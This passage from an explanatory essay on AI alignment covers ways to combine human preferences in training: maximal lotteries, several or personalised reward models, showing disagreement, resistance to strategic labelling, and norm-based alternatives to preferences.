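Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 80 to 20. The maximal lottery chooses A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. B loses to A by 20 points and C beats A by 60, but the lottery chooses B three times as often as C, so it wins half the time against A overall. It also wins half the time against B and against C.

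The method therefore works best when majority preferences form a cycle, since a scalar reward would have to contradict at least one of them. Halpern and colleagues also report that its worst-case distortion is about η/2, the lowest any method can guarantee. With a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds relative to policies that stay equally close to the reference policy.

When one response beats all the others, however, the lottery always chooses it. In the first example, that response is A, which 49% of people rank last. When there is a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Nearly identical responses can still change the mixture, although exact copies cannot. Training is also harder to follow than with a reward, because the opponent keeps changing.

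Halpern and colleagues list several recent training methods that use this kind of self-play. However, the distortion guarantee is proved for ideal policies, which a language model only approximates.

### Several rewards, or one for each user

A set of rewards can reproduce disagreements that a single reward distorts. In the first example, one reward could rank the responses A, B, C and another B, C, A. If the first has a weight of 0.51 and the second 0.49, they reproduce every percentage in the table exactly. A 2025 paper that shares four authors with "AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives" gives a method for fitting a small set of rewards in this way, without first sorting labellers into groups.

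A developer can then train a policy on each reward and either let users choose a policy or assign one at random for each request. Random assignment preserves variety, which may be especially useful in creative work, but a user may get a policy trained on someone else's preferences.

Personalised methods estimate a separate reward for each user. Few users would supply enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so these methods usually treat each person's reward as a weighted mixture of shared components, such as brevity and technical depth. A handful of choices may then be enough to estimate a user's weights.

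Gârbacea describes several ways to adapt the language model itself. A developer can store a small set of additional parameters for each user, send requests to specialised parts of the network, or include the user's preferences in the prompt. Prompting uses the fewest resources, but the developer has to summarise a long history to make it fit, and a prompt can change a model's tone more easily than its underlying reasoning.

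Personalisation works best for matters of taste. The costs are extra data, storage and the risk of reinforcing whatever a user already believes.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A system can also show users that people disagree. It might present several defensible answers together or write a statement that people with different views could accept.

A developer can let labellers approve more than one answer to a prompt to learn which answers to include, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia. When they kept only the most accepted of the three responses to each prompt, they kept the response in position A for 57 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14. When they counted every response that at least two of the three judges accepted, the totals were almost level, at 79, 80 and 73.

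Part of A's lead may come from how the analysis broke ties, which are common with only three judges. B received slightly more acceptances than A overall. The researchers did not train a reward model on these judgments.

Showing several answers is most useful for contested questions where each answer rests on a clear interpretation. It makes responses longer and leaves the choice to the user. It cannot help when the system has to take a single action, because a program that allocates a kidney must give it to one patient.

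### Strategic labelling

All these methods depend on what labellers report, and some labellers may gain by misreporting. In the first example, the 51% who like A best could rank B last, reporting the order A, C, B. A would then come first, because B's average win share would fall from 0.745 to 0.49, while A's would stay at 0.51 and C's would rise to 0.50.

Paid labellers have little reason to do this, and each would need many others to do the same. The risk is greater when developers learn from public ratings, since companies or political groups could organise campaigns to influence the ratings.

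Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can benefit from misreporting their preferences. One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a labeller at random and follows that person's preferences. In the example, it would choose A 51% of the time and B 49%. Lying cannot help, because a labeller's report matters only if that labeller is picked, and it then decides the outcome alone.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can at least approximately match the average effect of such a lottery. They also study rules that settle each question by a separate vote. These rules are strategyproof if extra support for an option never counts against it and only the side each person takes matters, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

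Surprisingly, ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof too. If labellers never make mistakes and each question is as common in training as it is in use, RLHF has the same average effect as letting a randomly chosen labeller answer each question.

This result applies to a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities its reward predicts. If a policy is instead trained to favour the highest-scoring response, moving B to the bottom of the ranking could still change which response it favours.

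Random dictatorship can also do very badly when a small minority cares intensely and everyone else has a slight preference the other way. It usually follows the majority in such cases, and its losses relative to the best outcome have no upper limit. In the four datasets, the losses were moderate because people's preferences did not conflict so sharply. Those calculations assume honest answers, so they do not show how people would behave if they could benefit from lying.

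Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a different safeguard for reward modelling, called Median-of-MLEs. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median of the estimates, so that one extreme set of answers has little influence. They prove that the method is approximately strategyproof.

### Preferences or norms

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. A preference records what someone would choose but not their reasons, and some values may not fit on a common scale. They propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on.

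A pharmacist's duty to refuse a dangerous dose does not depend on how many customers want it. People who disagree about one response may also agree about how an assistant should behave in general. Such agreement would remove some conflicts before anyone had to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

But people also disagree about norms, so someone needs a procedure for choosing them. Halpern and colleagues point out that writing a constitution for an AI system itself involves combining preferences, and that someone must use judgment when its principles conflict. A pharmacist's duties of honesty and kindness may require different answers to a frightened patient. If a developer trains a reward model on such principles, Hollender and Kraiczy's results apply, and the reward can contradict every principle at once.

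Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the people affected would have to negotiate these norms. Their proposal therefore moves the problem of combining judgments to an earlier stage, where people can discuss a small number of written rules and give reasons for them. The outcome would still depend on who takes part and how they settle their disagreements, but people could read the rules and object to them, which is much harder with the weights of a reward model.
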